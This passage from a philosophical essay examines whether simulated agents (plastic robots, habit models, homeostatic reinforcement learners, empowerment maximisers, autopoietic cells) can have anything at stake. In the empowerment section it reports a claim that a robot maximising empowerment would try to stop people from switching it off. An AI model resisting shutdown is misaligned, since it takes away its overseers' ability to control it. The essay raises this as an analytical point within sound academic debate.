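- Δw = δηp (zⱼ − z⁰)zᵢ, so its direction also depends on whether the sender fires above or below a threshold z⁰.
- Δw = δηp zⱼ(zᵢ − z⁰), which applies the threshold to the receiver.
- Δw = 0, so the connection never changes.

The factor δ keeps weights within limits, and η is a rate of change that evolution sets separately for each connection. The factor p is zero while the receiving neuron stays in its range, which switches the first three rules off. Because η can be negative, a change may push a neuron back into range or further out of it. The robot therefore has no built-in instruction for correcting an error. Its connections keep changing until the neurons settle.

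Di Paolo evolved the robots over many generations by scoring them and copying the better ones with small random changes. Each robot earned points for approaching lights and for keeping its neurons in range. During evolution it faced 6 lights, one after another, always with its sensors the right way round.

### What happened when the sensors were swapped

Di Paolo first tested the evolved robots on much longer series of lights, because plasticity could slowly ruin a skill that lasts for 6 lights, and a robot that eventually fails on its own is no use for studying recovery. He then took robots that stayed competent and swapped their left and right sensors. Like the cart after the same operation, they lost the ability to approach lights. The cart would never regain it, but the robots did in about half of the long-term stable runs, though only after a long period of failure. Di Paolo also found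 that robots could eventually recover from drastic changes to the strength of their motors and sensors.

The likely explanation is the way evolution met both demands at once. In a robot that recovers, the neurons stay in range when the sensors receive the kind of input that approaching a light produces. After the swap, the robot turns away from lights, its input changes, and some neurons leave their range. The weights then keep changing as long as the robot's behaviour drives neurons out of range. When the weights reach a combination that makes the robot approach lights again, the earlier kind of input returns, the neurons go back into range and the weights stop changing.

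Di Paolo never scored his robots for coping with swapped sensors during evolution, so their recovery was not itself a trained response. A sceptic can reply that he rewarded approaching lights and keeping neurons in range together, so it is no surprise that one brings back the other. But scoring two things together does not guarantee that they will depend on each other. A robot could score well on both by approaching lights and having neurons that stay in range whatever it does. After the swap, it would lose the light and never adapt, because nothing would trigger its plasticity. Di Paolo found that losing the light upset the neurons "in most cases", which implies that it sometimes did not, so whether the two depend on each other comes down to how the particular robot works.

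The sceptic has a stronger case about what the robot is protecting. The mechanism stops as soon as the neurons are in range, wherever the robot happens to be. If a set of weights kept the neurons in range while the robot circled in the dark, the robot would keep circling. The habit of approaching lights would then be dead and the robot intact. Di Paolo needs this to be possible for habits to have a fate of their own. But the mechanism favours the old habit over the new one only to the extent that evolution happened to make the old one the easiest way back to stability.

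Di Paolo has been frank about these weaknesses. With Iizuka, he listed the main faults of a later version that uses the same method:

- The designer fixes the ranges of neural activity arbitrarily, and they do not develop with the agent's history.
- Light matters to the agent only because selection tied light to neural stability. In an animal, by contrast, metabolism requires food and foraging supplies it.
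- The body, the sensors and the layout of the network are stable, so most of the system is not precarious.
- The agent does not generate its own identity.

The second fault is the most damaging. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe how much a designer may have to do to make a light relevant to a robot. Elio Tuci, Matt Quinn and Inman Harvey wanted to evolve a robot that would learn whether a light marked a hidden goal. The light was near the goal in half the cases and far from it in the other half. When the experimenters scored only arrivals at the goal, the robots ignored the light, always went the same way and were right half the time. The robots learned to use the light only after the experimenters gave early generations a bonus for approaching it.

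### An agent that gives itself instructions

Letting the agent choose its own goals seems an obvious improvement on having the designer choose light as the goal, but Di Paolo and Iizuka built such an agent to show what is wrong with this approach. The agent moves left and right beneath falling shapes. An outside signal of 0 makes it catch circles and avoid diamonds, and a signal of 1 makes it do the reverse. The best agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time.

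Di Paolo and Iizuka then replaced the outside signal with a circuit of two neurons that oscillates until a shape comes into view, then settles at a high or low value depending on where it is in its cycle. That value serves as the instruction. The agent now catches some circles and avoids others. Its behavior looks capricious, and someone who defines autonomy as choosing one's own goals might call it autonomous.

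But the two-neuron circuit could sit in another room and send its signal by radio, and the agent would behave exactly the same. The two parts are one system only because the designer chose to draw the boundary around both. Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that autonomy is a matter of how a system is organised, not a function it performs that an engineer can add as a module. The argument also works against an energy counter, since a second computer could keep the count and send it to the grid agent after every step.

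### A robot with two ways of life

In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) instead built a preference into the organisation of the whole agent. They drew on Spinoza's doctrine that each thing strives to persevere in its being, and translated striving into Ashby's terms. They counted a network as under tension while its connections were changing and as satisfied while they stayed the same.

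The simulated robot has separate sensors for two kinds of light, A and B, and a network of 10 neurons. Each internal neuron has two acceptable ranges of firing rate, 0.15 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.85. One range goes with approaching light A and the other with approaching B. Iizuka and Di Paolo mixed the assignment so that high activity does not always go with the same light. They also allowed only positive rates of change, so that plasticity always pushes a neuron towards a range, whereas in the earlier scheme it could also push it away.

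During evolution, Iizuka and Di Paolo scored the robots for reaching the right light with their neurons in the matching ranges. When both lights were present, one flickered and the robot had to go to the steady one. After evolution, they presented two steady lights, so nothing outside the robot indicated which to approach. They analysed one successful robot in depth because they wanted to show that their account of preference was coherent, not to measure how often such robots evolve.

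Over 100 presentations, that robot always went to one of the two lights, keeping the same choice for long stretches and switching only 4 times. During a stretch when it was heading for A, Iizuka and Di Paolo removed A and left B in place. The robot had been evolved to approach any single light, and it could detect both lights from the same distance. Yet at most of the removal times tested it did not go to B, so something in the state it had got into kept it searching for A.

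The robot's preference also depended on its surroundings. If the two lights swapped places early in an approach, the robot followed A to its new position, but if they swapped late, which put B very close, it switched to B. Its preference also changed less often when the surroundings varied less. It changed an average of 1.16 times per 100 presentations when the lights were placed randomly, and 0.25 times when each new pair appeared in the same position relative to the robot.

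The robot was also more committed to its preference at some times than at others. Iizuka and Di Paolo repeatedly reset it to the state it had been in at a given presentation and varied the positions of the lights. When reset to its state at the 20th presentation, it went to B almost regardless of where the lights were. When reset to its state at the 25th, just before the preference changed, its choice depended on their positions. No part of the network stores the preference or outputs it as an instruction, so the objection to the two-neuron circuit does not apply to this agent.

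The preference may not be precarious, however. Iizuka and Di Paolo switched off the robot's plasticity at the 20th presentation in one test and at the 50th in another. If the preference depended on continual upkeep, it should then have decayed. Instead, for the rest of each test, the robot kept approaching the light it had preferred when its weights froze. The preference lasts longer without the process that is supposed to maintain it, whereas a cell falls apart when its repair processes stop.

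A defender of the model can answer that plasticity both builds the preference up and breaks it down, so switching plasticity off is more like deep-freezing a cell than halting its repairs. The comparison is fair, but the model still has no process that wears the preference away when the robot stops acting on it. The weights are stored numbers, so a robot that did nothing for a year while its neurons stayed in range would end with the same preference.

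### Keeping two ways of seeing

Papert could switch between seeing with and without the spectacles while cycling, so learning the new way had not destroyed the old one. Santos and colleagues looked for the same ability in a three-neuron version of the light-seeking robot. They swapped its sensors every 250 seconds throughout its 15,000-second life. By the end, the best robot approached lights with its sensors either way round. It switched between the two conditions without any neuron leaving its range, so it no longer needed a disturbance of its neurons to change how it behaved.

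Santos and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence of spontaneous recovery than Di Paolo's. They also swapped the sensors during evolution, and their score rewarded robots for failing with swapped sensors in the first half of life and succeeding in the second, so they selected for the course of adaptation they then observed. Their analysis of how the robot adapted is more informative. As the robot learned to cope with swapped sensors, the pattern of neural activity behind its normal approach to lights changed too, although that approach worked as well as before.

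That makes it harder to say when a habit has died. If the habit is a particular pattern of neural activity, the robot lost its original habit without anyone noticing, but if the habit is approaching lights, it survived a complete change in that pattern. The second definition resembles Jonas's account of an organism, whose form persists while its matter changes. But Jonas's organism has to exchange its matter to persist, whereas the robot's original pattern would have continued indefinitely if the experimenters had left the sensors alone.

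### Habits that fade when nobody practises them

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, came closer to modelling a habit that depends on its own exercise. Instead of simulating neurons, they directly modelled the relation between sensing and moving. A robot's sensor readings and motor settings at any moment form a point in an abstract space, which has two dimensions if the robot has one sensor and one motor. As the robot behaves, the point traces a path, which the controller records as a series of nodes. Each node stores a position in the space, the direction and speed at which the point was moving there, and a weight that determines the node's influence. When the robot later comes near a recorded position, the nodes there push its motors to repeat what they did before.

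Nodes lose weight over time and regain it when the robot passes through similar states. Egbert and Barandiaran compare this to a footpath across grass, which people follow because it is worn and keep worn by following it. In their simulations, some patterns of behaviour came to sustain themselves this way, each depending on the controller, the robot's body and its surroundings together. No reward signal determined which patterns the robot kept. Gillard, Fix and Dutech (2022), in *[Re] Modeling habits as self-sustained patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, published a replication study of the model, along with their code.

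Egbert and Barandiaran point out in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) that almost anything can count as solving a problem. A bottle lid solves the problem of spills, but it has no problem of its own. They think a robot whose habits vanish unless it re-enacts them would have a problem of its own, even if it never did anything useful. In their simulations, robots developed several habits each, and the habits of robots with vision resembled one another more than they resembled those of robots with hearing. So the form of a habit was not arbitrary, although nobody had specified it. Woolford's doctoral thesis (2023) added three more computational models of habits as self-maintaining structures.

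The footpath also supplies an objection, because a path across a park disappears when people stop using it, yet nothing is at stake for the path. Being self-reinforcing and liable to fade is therefore not enough. An enactivist can say that the path lacks adaptivity because it does nothing when it starts to grow over, but the same is true of the loop of marks on the grid. The loop guides an agent already on it but cannot bring back one that has strayed. Egbert and Barandiaran's nodes do somewhat better because they draw nearby behaviour into the familiar pattern, which makes a habit robust but gives it no way to detect that it is fading. Di Paolo's light-seeking robot responds to trouble by rewiring itself, but its habit would not fade from disuse. To meet the enactivist requirements, a model would need both a habit that fades from disuse and the ability to respond to trouble.

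Defenders of this view would also need to explain whose stakes these are. A smoker who wants to quit is glad when the habit dies, so if anything was at stake for the habit, it was not at stake for the smoker in the same way. William James's remark that animals are "bundles of habit", which Egbert and Barandiaran quote, suggests an answer. A single habit may be too little to count as an agent, but a set of habits that support one another could form an operationally closed system, in which losing one endangers the rest. A person who gives up cycling to work, for example, may also lose the café on the route and the friends who met there. Something would then be at stake for the agent, because the agent would consist of the habits. Robots with several habits are a step in that direction, but a robot can have several habits without those habits depending on one another for their existence.

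### Whether a simulated habit is a habit

Suppose someone copies the light-seeking robot's network from the simulation into the computer of a physical robot with wheels and light sensors. The neurons are still numbers in a memory chip, governed by the same equation. But when the sensors are swapped, the robot now drives away from a real lamp, and if it recovers, it finds its way back. It would be odd to call the physical robot's habit simulated just because its controller runs on a computer. Simulated neurons can therefore support a real habit, even though simulated digestion can't digest real food.

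In the experiments, though, the lamp and the wheels were simulated too. A habit in Di Paolo's sense includes both the behaviour and the connections that produce it, and only the connections were the same kind of thing they would be in a physical robot. Whether the behaviour can be real within a simulated world is part of the general dispute over models and the things they model. Di Paolo and Iizuka treat their own agents only as models. They say that neither the self-instructing agent nor the robot with two preferences comes close to being an instance of autonomy, and that a model can clarify what autonomy requires without being autonomous.

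A physical body would not make the habit precarious either. Connections in a brain consist of proteins that degrade and need replacing, so part of a habit's fragility comes from the living tissue that carries it. A memory chip keeps its numbers whether or not the behaviour they produce continues, and a programmer who wants them to fade has to write a rule, as in the grid. But a habit can be overwritten without any such rule. When plasticity changes the robot's weights to suit swapped sensors, the old values are lost because the new behaviour needs the same connections. This kind of competition also occurs in brains, and it gives a habit in a computer at least one way to be lost that does not imitate the decay of living matter. Di Paolo and Iizuka still leave open whether identities at the level of behaviour are possible without a body that physically constructs itself.

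## The view that regulating an internal variable is enough

A more permissive view, which builds on Ashby's idea of an essential variable, holds that an agent has something at stake if it must keep some internal quantity within limits to keep acting. The agent need not remake its body or its habits. An animal does better or worse as its blood sugar moves towards or away from the level it needs. On this view, a program with such a quantity does better or worse in the same sense, whatever it runs on.

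Froese and Ziemke objected to such limits because an experimenter can draw one anywhere, as with the line across the middle of the table. A defender of the permissive view can reply that Froese and Ziemke's robot carried on as before when it crossed the line. If entering the left half of the grid really ended the agent's run, the left half would be as real a danger to that agent as a cliff is to a sheep, even though a programmer had created the danger.

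The view also has a mathematical form, homeostatically regulated reinforcement learning (HRRL), in which an agent earns reward by bringing its internal states closer to their set points.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides how much reward each event brings, and the agent learns to collect as much as it can. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out that this doesn't explain what makes anything rewarding to a living thing. They answer that reward comes from inside the body. They build on *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, in which Keramati and Gutkin (2014) revived the psychologist Clark Hull's theory from the 1940s that animals act to reduce their needs.

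Keramati and Gutkin describe an animal's internal state as a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point h*. The drive is the distance of the whole state from its set point:

D = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive rises. Reward is the drive before an event minus the drive after it, so an event is rewarding if it brings the state closer to its set point and punishing if it pushes the state away.

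The grid agent has one internal quantity, its energy. In this example, the set point is 10 and the drive is the squared distance from it (n = 2, m = 1), ignoring for now the unit of energy that each step uses. At energy 4, the drive is 36. Food worth 5 takes the agent to 9, where the drive is 1, so the reward is +35. At energy 9, the same food takes the agent to 14, where the drive is 16, so the reward is −15. The same food gives a hungrier agent a larger reward, such as +55 at energy 2.

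This improves on the value modules that Di Paolo criticised, in which a designer assigns a fixed score to each kind of event. Here the value of food depends on the agent's condition, which depends on what the agent has been doing. Squaring the distance also makes the agent cautious. Starting from 10, a certain loss of 2 units gives a drive of 4, while an even chance of losing 4 or nothing gives an average drive of 8, so the agent does better to take the certain loss. Keramati and Gutkin connect this caution with survival, because a rare but severe deviation can threaten an animal's life even when frequent small ones do not.

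The significance of putting the reward inside the body is less clear. If the program calculated +35 and −15 in the part of the code labelled "environment" and sent the result to the agent, the agent would learn the same behaviour. Di Paolo and Iizuka's point about the two-neuron circuit in another room applies here. Yoshida and colleagues themselves warn against taking the words "internal" and "external" too seriously, because the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define.

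### Why collecting reward keeps the agent near its set point

Keramati and Gutkin's central result is that an agent that maximizes this reward also stays as close as possible to its set point, provided it discounts future rewards. Discounting means multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose the drive starts at D₀ and passes through D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₖ. The total discounted reward is

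R = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … + γᵏ⁻¹(Dₖ₋₁ − Dₖ)

and the total discounted deviation is

S = D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Dₖ

Every drive between the first and the last appears twice in R. The agent loses D₁ when it arrives at that state and gets back γD₁ when it leaves, for a net loss of (1 − γ)D₁. The same holds for D₂, with everything multiplied by γ, and so on along the path. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the path ends at the set point, where the last drive is zero. Then

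R = D₀ − (1 − γ)S

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so whatever makes R larger makes S smaller.

The result fails without discounting. If γ = 1, the intermediate drive values cancel and R is D₀ − Dₖ. An agent that goes from energy 4 to energy 10 then earns 36, whether it goes straight there or first sinks to energy 1. Keramati and Gutkin compare the problem to an hour's hill walk between two fixed points, with height standing for drive. A walker who cares more about the near future hurries down and stays at the bottom for as long as possible, whereas one who weights every moment equally can make up for any climb with a later descent. They propose this as a reason why animals discount future rewards.

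Because the agent adds up future rewards, it can also act before it has any need. Keramati and Gutkin use as a test case an experiment in which rats received a distinctive signal before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same. An Ashby-style regulator could not have done so, because it acts only after a variable has left its limits. Acting early against a coming deviation is close to what Di Paolo means by adaptivity, and an HRRL agent can learn to do it without a separate rule for each danger.

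### What happens when the agent dies first

Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers only paths that end at the set point, and a starving agent's path does not. If death ends the run after k steps, with the drive at Dₖ, the algebra leaves one more term:

R = D₀ − (1 − γ)S − γᵏDₖ

The extra term equals what the agent would lose if it stayed at drive Dₖ forever. In terms of reward, then, starving to death is the same as being permanently stuck at the point of starvation.

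Maximising reward and minimising deviation now favour different actions. Take γ = 0.9, let each step use 1 unit of energy again, and start the grid agent with 1 unit, so that D₀ = 81. If it moves to an empty cell, its energy reaches 0, the drive reaches 100 and the run ends. Its total deviation S is 100 and its total reward R is −19. Suppose instead that it moves to a cell with food, its energy rises to 5, and food then arrives just fast enough to keep it there. The drive stays at 25 for ever, so S is 250 and R is +56. An agent that maximised reward would eat, but one that minimised deviation would choose to starve, because a dead agent accumulates no more deviation.

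So the reward handles starvation better than the goal of minimising deviation does, but only because starvation happens far from the set point. Suppose there is a trapdoor under the food, and an agent with 6 units steps onto it, eats, reaches exactly 10 and drops out of the grid. It has earned +16, the most it could earn from that starting point. If it had lived on, its energy would have fallen below 10 again before the next meal, lowering its total. An agent that kept what it learned from one run to the next could therefore learn to head for trapdoors. The reward doesn't penalise ceasing to exist as such. That is a serious gap for a view that bases an agent's stakes on its having to keep acting, although a designer could fill it by adding a penalty for death.

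Keramati and Gutkin discuss how an animal could learn to avoid lethal states without entering them. They simulated an agent that starts 30 units from its set point and moves one unit up or down on each trial. It begins with no preference, so the chance that it moves in a given direction z times in a row is 2⁻ᶻ, and it usually turns back before going far. Each move away from the set point brings a punishment, which makes the agent less likely to repeat that move. Over a million trials, one agent never got more than 40 units from its set point. Among 100,000 agents that each ran for 1,500 trials, the greatest distance was 61.

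However, Keramati and Gutkin describe no fatal state in this simulation. If there had been a lethal limit at 35, about one agent in 32 would have reached it in its first five moves. Their result is reassuring for an animal that starts well inside its limits, but one born close to them would need some inherited caution.

### Moving the set point to zero

The programmer chose 10 as the set point in the grid. If the programmer changes it to 0 and leaves everything else the same, the drive is 16 at energy 4 and 9 at energy 3, so the agent earns +7 for losing a unit of energy. The same learning algorithm, working just as well as before, now teaches the agent to avoid food until its energy reaches 0 and the run ends. Because the agent dies at its set point, the extra term for death is also zero, and the agent has collected all the available reward.

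Critics of the permissive view can take this as proof that the norm belongs to the designer. The agent pursues whatever target value the programmer set, and it would be strange to say that editing a line of code made starvation good for it.

Overeating raises a related difficulty. To explain it, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, whatever the agent's condition. With squared distance, a meal containing K units of nutrient then gives the same reward as it would without the bonus if the set point were higher by T/2K. In the grid, a bonus of 10 on food worth 5 has the same effect as raising the set point by 1, to 11, or as the agent underestimating its own energy by 1 unit. Someone watching the agent eat could not tell whether it had a higher set point, a weakness for tasty food or an inaccurate reading of its energy. Only the last two sound like mistakes, so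 something other than behaviour has to distinguish a need from a mistake.

The best reply to the critics is that selection could determine an agent's set point, as evolution does for animals. Keramati and Gutkin suggest treating the set point and the shape of the drive as free parameters that evolution adjusts. They identify the drive with surprise in Friston's sense, so a species' set point is the state its members are most likely to occupy once evolution has settled. In the grid, a programmer could similarly give a thousand agents random set points between 0 and 20 and copy, with small changes, every agent that lasts 100 steps. Agents with a set point of 0 would leave no copies. After enough generations, most of the set points would keep agents fed, and the programmer would not have picked any of them.

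On this reply, the set point is only the agent's means of staying alive, and it can be a bad one. Like the rats that worked for cocaine until they died, the agent that starves itself pursues something other than what it needs. Its needs depend on the condition that ends the run, which the programmer did not change when editing the set point. Similarly, during an infection the brain can raise the body's target temperature, causing a fever, and a patient at 38°C may shiver as if cold. The new target is good for the patient only if it helps the patient recover, so the target cannot be the final standard.

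The critics can't dismiss this by repeating that somebody wrote the program, since a bacterium assembled by chemists would need food like any other. But the reply moves the agent's norm from the set point to the rule that ends the run at zero, and a rat has nothing like that rule. A rat's blood sugar fuels its brain, including the parts that regulate blood sugar. The grid agent's energy doesn't power its controller. The computer runs the controller equally well at energy 1 and at energy 10, and stops at 0 only because of one line of code. The permissive view therefore has to hold that this line is enough to give the agent something at stake.

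### Agents whose bodies run down

In Keramati and Gutkin's original version, an agent's internal state changes only when the agent acts, so it could reach its set point once and never need to act again. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, fixed this by making time continuous and letting the internal state drift by itself. Reward becomes the rate at which the drive falls, and the same equivalence holds in the form V = d + ln(γ)J, where V is the total discounted reward from now on, d is the present drive and J is the total discounted drive from now on. Since ln(γ) is negative, maximising V minimises J. They say that a quantity outside its bounds may kill the agent, but J adds up the drive over an endless future, so this proof leaves out death as well.

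Laurencon and colleagues also gave their simulated agent two kinds of fatigue. Walking too much tires its muscles until it has to rest, and going too long without sleep leaves it unable to do anything but sleep. The agent uses one neural network to learn how its body responds to its actions and a second to estimate J. After training, the estimate was lowest near whichever resource the agent lacked, which suggests the agent had learned where to find what it needed.

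Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) describe a later version in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, with two resources whose set points are 1 and 2. They ran it for 6,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 14,000 iterations. At first the agent wandered, and its stores of both resources fell to zero and then below, which the researchers call a "shock state". It kept exploring, found the resources and learned to walk directly between them. After about the 3,000th iteration, neither store fell below 1 again.

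The agent can keep exploring with a protein store below zero, a condition no animal can be in. It therefore does not have to keep its stores within limits to go on acting, so by the permissive view's own standard those stores give it nothing at stake. Fatigue does limit what the agent can do, since it must rest past a certain threshold, but Laurencon and colleagues left fatigue out of the drive. They also note that their agent's runs, unlike those of other researchers' agents, do not end when an internal state strays too far. A system can evidently regulate a quantity very well without depending on it or having anything at stake in it.

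Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, did include an ending. Their agent is a simulated four-legged animal that has to learn from scratch to control its eight motorised joints. It moves around a walled arena containing ten red and ten blue food balls. A neural network receives 27 numbers about the body's posture and movement, 40 about the distance and direction of food, and 2 about the levels of a red and a blue nutrient. Every 0.05 seconds, the network sets the force at each joint.

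Both nutrients have a set point of 0. In the basic version, each falls by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball of the right colour adds 0.1. If either nutrient leaves the range from −1 to 1, the episode ends, which Yoshida and colleagues call death. An animal that started at its set point and ate nothing would die after about 6,670 steps, or five and a half minutes of simulated time. Eating too much can also kill it. If the animal survives, the episode ends after 60,000 steps, or 50 minutes.

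The reward is 100 times the fall in squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for leaning over and for using force. A red ball gives a reward of about +9 when red is at −0.5 and blue is at 0, and −1 when both are at 0. Yoshida and colleagues added the two penalties to make training easier, so the agent did not learn its posture from homeostasis alone. Training took up to 150 million steps, in 500 rounds.

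The trained simulated animals walked, found food and chose it according to what they lacked. Yoshida and colleagues compared them with real animals using a method from nutritional biology, in which biologists restrict an animal to food with the wrong balance of nutrients and record how it compromises between eating too much of one and too little of the other. The researchers reproduced three patterns known from locusts by changing only how the simulated body handled nutrients. For example, animals that could convert a surplus of one nutrient into the other ate only when they were short of both. The reward was the same in every case, so the differences came from the body and from what each animal learned by living in it. This is good evidence that HRRL can generate needs in a richer sense than a list of scores.

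Another experiment shows how loosely the reward is tied to survival. Yoshida and colleagues trained animals whose drive weighted blue 2, 4, 8 or 16 times as heavily as red. As they expected, the animals controlled red less closely as its weight fell. Whatever the weights, an animal still died when its red level reached −1. Yet at a ratio of 16 to 1, death from lack of red counts for less than an eighth as much in the drive as it did before. In the tests of how each animal handled unbalanced food, too few animals survived some combinations for Yoshida and colleagues to report an average.

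The nutrients do not power the legs either. An animal with red at −0.99 can push as hard as a well-fed one until the ending rule stops it a moment later. Yoshida and colleagues describe the nutrients as entirely hypothetical. That is reasonable in a model of feeding, but it means that only the ending rule makes the nutrients matter to the animal's activity.

A designer can also put another agent's needs into the drive. Laurencon and colleagues suggest that in a simulated colony, each agent's welfare could depend on a weighted average of all the members' internal states. Suppose two grid agents each have a set point of 10, and one is at energy 9 while its partner is at 4. The first agent finds food worth 5, which it can eat or give away. If its drive contains only its own energy, it gets no reward for giving the food away, even if it can read its partner's energy exactly. If the programmer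 adds the partner's squared distance from the set point to the drive, the same gift produces a reward of +35. So an HRRL agent that can read a quantity accurately still has no reason to change it unless that quantity enters the drive or affects something that does, and the designer decides what the drive includes.

### A value without a set point

A measure called empowerment might spare the designer that decision. Empowerment is the amount of influence an agent's actions can have on what it senses afterwards. For an agent in a given state,

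E = max I(S′; A)

where A is the agent's action and S′ its next sensor reading. I is the mutual information between them, meaning the number of bits that the action tells us about the reading. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might distribute its choices among its actions, so E measures what the agent could do and not what it actually does.

Suppose the grid agent senses only which cell it is in, and nothing once its run has ended. In an open cell, its four moves lead to four different readings, so it has log₂4 = 2 bits of empowerment. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so it has three possible readings and about 1.6 bits. With 1 unit of energy and no food nearby, every move ends the run, so it has 0 bits. If one neighbouring cell contains food, it has two possible outcomes and 1 bit. An agent that looks far enough ahead to keep its empowerment high will therefore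 go to the food, even though nobody programmed it to value food.

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose empowerment as the intrinsic value that Froese and Ziemke found missing in robots. An agent can calculate its empowerment from its sensors, its actions and how these are connected, without being given a goal. Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero empowerment as the viability boundary, because an agent that can no longer affect what it senses can't rescue itself. A switched-off robot has no empowerment even if its battery is full, so they infer that a robot designed to maintain its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off.

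Guckelsberger and Salge also use empowerment to explain how things can go better or worse for an agent that can only be intact or destroyed. Their example is an agent crossing a narrow bridge in a strong wind. It is equally intact in the middle and at the edge, but at the edge the wind is more likely to blow it off, so it has less empowerment there. They conclude that empowerment meets Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity.

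Maximising empowerment has an advantage over a set point. If the programmer changed the grid so that runs ended at 10 units as well as at 0, an HRRL agent with a set point of 10 would keep steering towards a level that ended its run. An agent that maximised empowerment would learn to stop eating before it reached 10, because its value depends on where its options run out. But the programmer still has to decide that influence is worth having, and could change "maximise" to "minimise", in which case the agent would look for the quickest way to end its run.

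Guckelsberger and Salge concede that maximising empowerment does not by itself make an agent's existence precarious. If the programmer deleted the rule that ends runs, an agent in an open cell would keep its 2 bits of empowerment for ever and have nothing to lose. They still claim that a system which keeps its empowerment above zero achieves operational closure, because it needs influence to preserve its influence. This dependence is circular, but closure requires a system's processes to enable one another. In the grid, most of what gives the agent its influence is code that the agent never alters. Zero empowerment also does not always mean death in living things. A patient under general anaesthetic cannot affect what they sense, yet their metabolism continues and they wake up when the drug wears off.

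### What reinforcement learning leaves to the designer

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Banafsheh Rafiee and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, want AI researchers to take enactivism seriously. They treat whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour as a separate question from whether the criteria it uses are its own.

Supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, does badly on both counts. A control system such as a thermostat does better on the first, because it continually measures how far it is from its target. Reinforcement learning goes further, since an agent can evaluate a whole course of action by its eventual results. On the second, Rafiee and Sutton concede the enactivists' point, because a designer specifies the reward function, just as a designer specifies a control system's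 set point. They think active inference and curiosity-based rewards make evaluation more agent-centred, but that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized".

The concession carries some weight because Rafiee and Sutton have every reason to think well of reinforcement learning. But it is a judgement about the field, supported by conceptual comparisons and no experiments. It is also ambiguous. If "externally specified" means that someone outside the agent chose the reward, the objection is weak, because evolution helped shape animals' rewards too. Their other wording, that the standard should arise from the agent's own organisation, is stronger. HRRL fails that test regardless of who chose its set point, because a programmer can replace the set point without changing the rest of the agent, whereas nobody can change how much glucose a rat's brain needs without changing the brain.

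Rafiee and Sutton ask what self-maintenance could mean for an artificial agent and suggest battery state, hardware integrity or learned competence, but they do not say what would pass the test. A robot with a flat battery is still intact, as Froese and Ziemke noted. Damaged hardware is a real loss, but avoiding damage does not amount to rebuilding oneself. Learned competence may be the most promising of the three for a program, because a program can lose it even without a rule that ends runs. A neural network that keeps learning often loses old skills as it acquires new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, though its designers can usually undo the loss by loading a saved copy.

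## The view that a pattern in a computational world can be precarious in its own right

The grid agent dies only because a line of code ends its run. Some researchers have built simulated patterns that can die without such a line, because each falls apart when its parts stop interacting in the ways that hold it together. On the view this section examines, a pattern that falls apart has really ceased to exist, even though no physical object has been destroyed.

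The case for this view rests on the idea that organisation is what matters. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, describes autopoiesis as a definition of a cell's organisation that does not depend on which molecules compose the cell. If so, the same organisation in another medium should also produce itself, under that medium's laws instead of those of chemistry. Maturana and Varela reserved the word "living" for autopoiesis "in the physical space" (quoted in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*). A defender of the view can accept this, because a pattern in a computer might have an existence to lose even if it is not alive.

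### Declared deaths

Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul call a limit on survival extrinsic if somebody imposes it from outside and intrinsic if it arises from the system's own organisation (*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, 2024). A rule that an agent dies when its energy counter reaches zero is extrinsic. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer say that most deaths in serious biological modelling are extrinsic too (*Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, 2026). They cite a detailed simulation of *E. coli* colonies under antibiotics, in which a bacterium dies when a hole in its cell wall passes a set size. Nobody can yet simulate a whole bacterium from its molecules up, so modellers assume that the cell exists and specify the conditions under which it dies.

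An intrinsic limit requires a different kind of model. Beer and colleagues say the individual has to emerge from an underlying medium, so that it can decay back into that medium when it loses its integrity. In such a model, the programmer writes rules only for the medium.

### A cell made of links

Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe described the first model of this kind in 1974, in the first journal article to explain autopoiesis. As *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) recounts, three kinds of particle float about at random on a square grid: substrate, catalyst and links. The simulated cell forms and maintains itself in four steps:

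1. Two substrate particles near the catalyst combine into one link.
2. Links bond into chains, and a chain can close into a ring with the catalyst inside.
3. Substrate passes through the ring, but the catalyst and loose links do not, so new links collect inside.
4. Links in the ring decay at random, and a loose link that drifts into the gap closes it.

If a gap stays open too long, the catalyst can drift out. The ring then gets no new links and decays. The program has no code that defines a cell or specifies when it dies.

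More than twenty years later, McMullin and Varela (1997) tried to rebuild the model from its published description and found that the description lacked a critical rule, which stops loose links from bonding near an existing chain. They recovered the rule from unpublished source code for an early version. Without it, the links inside the ring bond to one another and can no longer move, so few remain free to repair a gap.

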